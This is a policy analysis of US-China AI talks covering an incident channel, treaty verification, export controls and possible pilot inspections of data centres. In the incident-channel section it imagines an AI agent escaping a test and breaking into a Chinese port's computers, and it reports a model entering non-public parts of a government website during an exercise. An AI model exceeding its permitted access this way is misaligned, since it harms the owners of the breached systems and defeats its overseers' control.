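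In a 10 November speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. This is the closest to verification of any topic the governments have mentioned. Two countries that use the same tests could at least understand each other's results. But China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing as a topic.

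Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that they agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry wrote that Xi had called for human control of AI, but that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The military promise would be very hard to check, because an army could claim that an officer had approved an attack and an outsider would have no way to tell whether the officer had made the decision.

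### What the incident channel could do

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not explained who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

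Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. This is plausible, since an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website during an internal exercise in June 2026. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and must decide how to respond. An American official can use the channel to tell them it was an accident.

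But a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. To believe the American official, the Chinese side would want to see the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, and to know that nobody had altered them. If the company had regularly sent hashes of its records to a neutral body, Chinese experts could confirm that it had not rewritten them after the incident. They would still have to decide whether the original records were true.

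The channel therefore allows communication but not verification, though it could still help by giving officials and engineers on both sides a reason to agree on terms and evidence. EconoTimes reports a similar suggestion from Kyle Chan of the think tank Brookings. He thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

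The channel also has to last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing arrangement that draws on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if they are regular, cover a narrow subject and have some value to both sides. The new dialogue does not clearly meet the first two conditions, because in September the governments scheduled only the next exchange, and "risks and benefits" could cover almost anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The loss of the Geneva talks shows why a single meeting isn't enough.

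### Where the two governments stand on binding rules

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the same speech, he said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. These remarks leave room for a narrow agreement with China, but a treaty with an international inspectorate is the kind of regulation he said he opposed.

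China's official position is more favourable to international rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Before the September talks, Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to an American specialist quoted by ThePrint.

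None of this is an offer to admit inspectors. A government can support common rules because it wants to help write them, or because it expects them to restrain its rival more than itself. Rules and standards would also place little burden on China if each country checked its own companies. To learn whether China would accept verification, American negotiators would have to propose a specific inspection and see how China responded.

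ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump called warnings about AI a conspiracy to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Verification could partly address these suspicions by showing that both countries were obeying the same limit. It would not make the limit fair, because if both countries stopped training larger models, whichever was ahead would stay ahead.

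The United States and China also disagree about why they are talking. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May, Bessent doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading, and spoke of rolling out American practices and values to the world. Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. A government that thinks its rival is negotiating out of weakness will probably expect to set the terms, and neither government is likely to accept inspections that apply only to itself.

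### What polls and experts can tell us

Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute wanted to hold off on superintelligence until it was safe. This shows support for a goal but not for any particular way of enforcing it, since someone could hold this view and still object to Chinese officials inspecting a data centre in Virginia. Polls in which people say that AI is moving too fast have the same limitation.

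A more useful poll would describe the inspections and make clear that they applied to both countries. For example, a pollster could ask 2,000 Americans about a treaty with China that limits the largest training runs. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read that Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres and American inspectors could visit Chinese ones. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second supported the treaty, the difference would be much larger than the margin of error, which is about four percentage points. The pollster could then conclude that inspections themselves had reduced support. (The percentages are invented.)

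Even that would measure only what voters in one of the two countries think. Governments can ignore public opinion, and a president who wanted a treaty might change voters' minds.

The expert reviews of verification methods are no substitute for such a poll. RAND's 18 interviews, for instance, were mostly about whether the methods would work, and MIRI assumed very determined governments in its ratings. Journalists covering the US–China talks quote specialists' individual opinions. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that the September talks would probably have limited results but that an incident channel would be an important start. The prediction was good, but it was about an alert system, which is much easier to accept than an inspection.

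### Does verification or political will have to come first?

Some researchers argue that states won't sign an agreement until they can verify compliance. The review by Harack and colleagues supports the more moderate claim that better verification can make states more willing to sign.

The claim is too strong as a general rule, since neither the Lima statement on nuclear weapons nor the Biological Weapons Convention has any means of checking compliance. But a promise like the one in Lima is easy to keep if neither government wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. A limit on AI training could make a country lose its lead in AI, so its government would have a much stronger reason to cheat and to worry that its rival was cheating.

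Scher and Thiergart take the opposite view, that political will comes first. They argue that inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology if governments wanted an agreement badly enough to let them in. Nuclear history gives this view some support, since the discoveries in Iraq worried many governments enough to accept wider inspections. However, Coe and Vaynman found that even a worried government may refuse inspections that would expose its military weaknesses.

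A simple example shows how the two are connected. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | −10 |
| State races | 8 | 4 |

The state would like both countries to hold back, but its worst outcome is holding back alone. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above 87.5%, so the state needs very good verification before it will sign.

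Now suppose the government becomes more afraid of a disaster, and every outcome in which anyone races becomes 4 points worse. The same calculation gives a threshold of 70%. A state that was 80% sure of its rival would have refused to sign before and would now agree. But if it was only 50% sure, it would still refuse. (The numbers are invented.)

Fear of a disaster can therefore make up for some weakness in verification, but not for having almost none. Neither political will nor verification technology has to be complete before work on the other begins, but starting with the technology makes practical sense because politics can change much faster. A serious accident could make governments want a treaty within weeks, whereas Harack and colleagues think states need about five years of serious effort before they can verify detailed rules for data centres. If governments wait for an accident before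 they start developing the technology, they may have to choose between very intrusive inspections and a treaty they can't check.

### Whether a halt is feasible

Amodei rejects a pause but supports coordination with China and welcomes the incident channel. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So at least part of the objection to a halt depends on how dangerous AI is, not on whether anyone can verify the halt.

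If MIRI is right about the danger, being ahead of China is worth very little, because the winner would die too. The US and Chinese governments would then both benefit from a halt, but they would have to be convinced of the danger, and each would need enough confidence that the other had stopped. MIRI's draft treaty tries to provide that confidence through low limits on training and close monitoring of chips.

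MIRI and Amodei disagree less about feasibility than they seem to. MIRI does not claim that today's governments would sign its treaty, and Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible is most convincing when applied to today's governments. Trump's speech in Shenzhen is good evidence for that narrower claim, but weak evidence about what governments would do after a disaster, or if their own experts told them that one was likely.

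Amodei's own plan also faces political resistance. It needs the US government to support limits on the pace of AI, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the latest proposals. If government opposition makes a halt infeasible, the same reasoning counts against limits on pace, although a smaller restriction would probably meet less opposition.

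Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic about binding rules. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Governments have already made a start on reporting and audits. The United States and China have agreed in principle to report incidents to each other, and the White House accord calls for audits of American companies, though both arrangements are voluntary or vague. Neither government has accepted verification between rival states.

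Martin and Kelly's claim is about what rules could do, so it doesn't show whether governments would agree to them. They published it on 18 November, a day before Trump rejected global regulation. If they are right, governments can still refuse, but can no longer excuse it by saying that AI is impossible to control.

### Do export controls make inspections harder?

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The Trump administration is doing something similar. On 16 November, three days before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

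Export controls could interfere with inspections. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones. An honest declaration would show American officials where their export controls had failed, and the officials could then punish the smugglers and close the gaps. China would therefore have a reason to hide those chips even if it otherwise meant to obey the treaty. The United States could promise not to use the declarations this way, but that would help only if China believed the promise.

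The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. If China made more of its own chips, a verifier tracking chips from the factory would need access to Chinese factories too.

There are also good arguments for the export controls. They leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find. The United States could also offer to relax them in return for inspections, much as the nuclear treaty offers access to civilian nuclear energy. Bessent argues that keeping the US lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to keep the controls if negotiations fail.

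So far, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed on the incident channel while earlier restrictions were in force, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new ones. But an inspection would require China to reveal how many chips it has, which a warning about an accident does not, so inspections are a much harder test of whether the two policies are compatible.

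### What would count as evidence of a change

Statements about human control are weak evidence because they cost a government almost nothing. Actions are better evidence if they cost money, reveal something embarrassing or let a rival see something it couldn't see before. These would be signs that verification was becoming more acceptable, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The two governments publish the same definition of a reportable incident and name the offices that will staff the channel.
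2. One of them uses the channel to report an incident that the other had not discovered.
3. Both pay for research on verification equipment, and let each other's engineers examine the designs.
4. They carry out a joint pilot inspection at one commercial data centre in each country.
5. Each passes a law that lets foreign inspectors enter privately owned data centres.

A pilot inspection could be modest. Inspectors from each country might spend a week counting chips at a site that does no military work, then install a device that records network traffic for a month. Counting the chips would be easy, so the more useful results would be how long the governments took to agree on the rules, which rooms they kept closed, and whether the host let the inspectors take their equipment home.

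A refusal, especially of a reciprocal visit to a site with few secrets, would suggest that better privacy technology alone would not solve the problem. If both governments agreed to the visit but argued about the traffic recorder, researchers would know to work on the recorder.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they set a date and place for a pilot inspection, that would be much better evidence of a change in their stance on verification than another joint statement.
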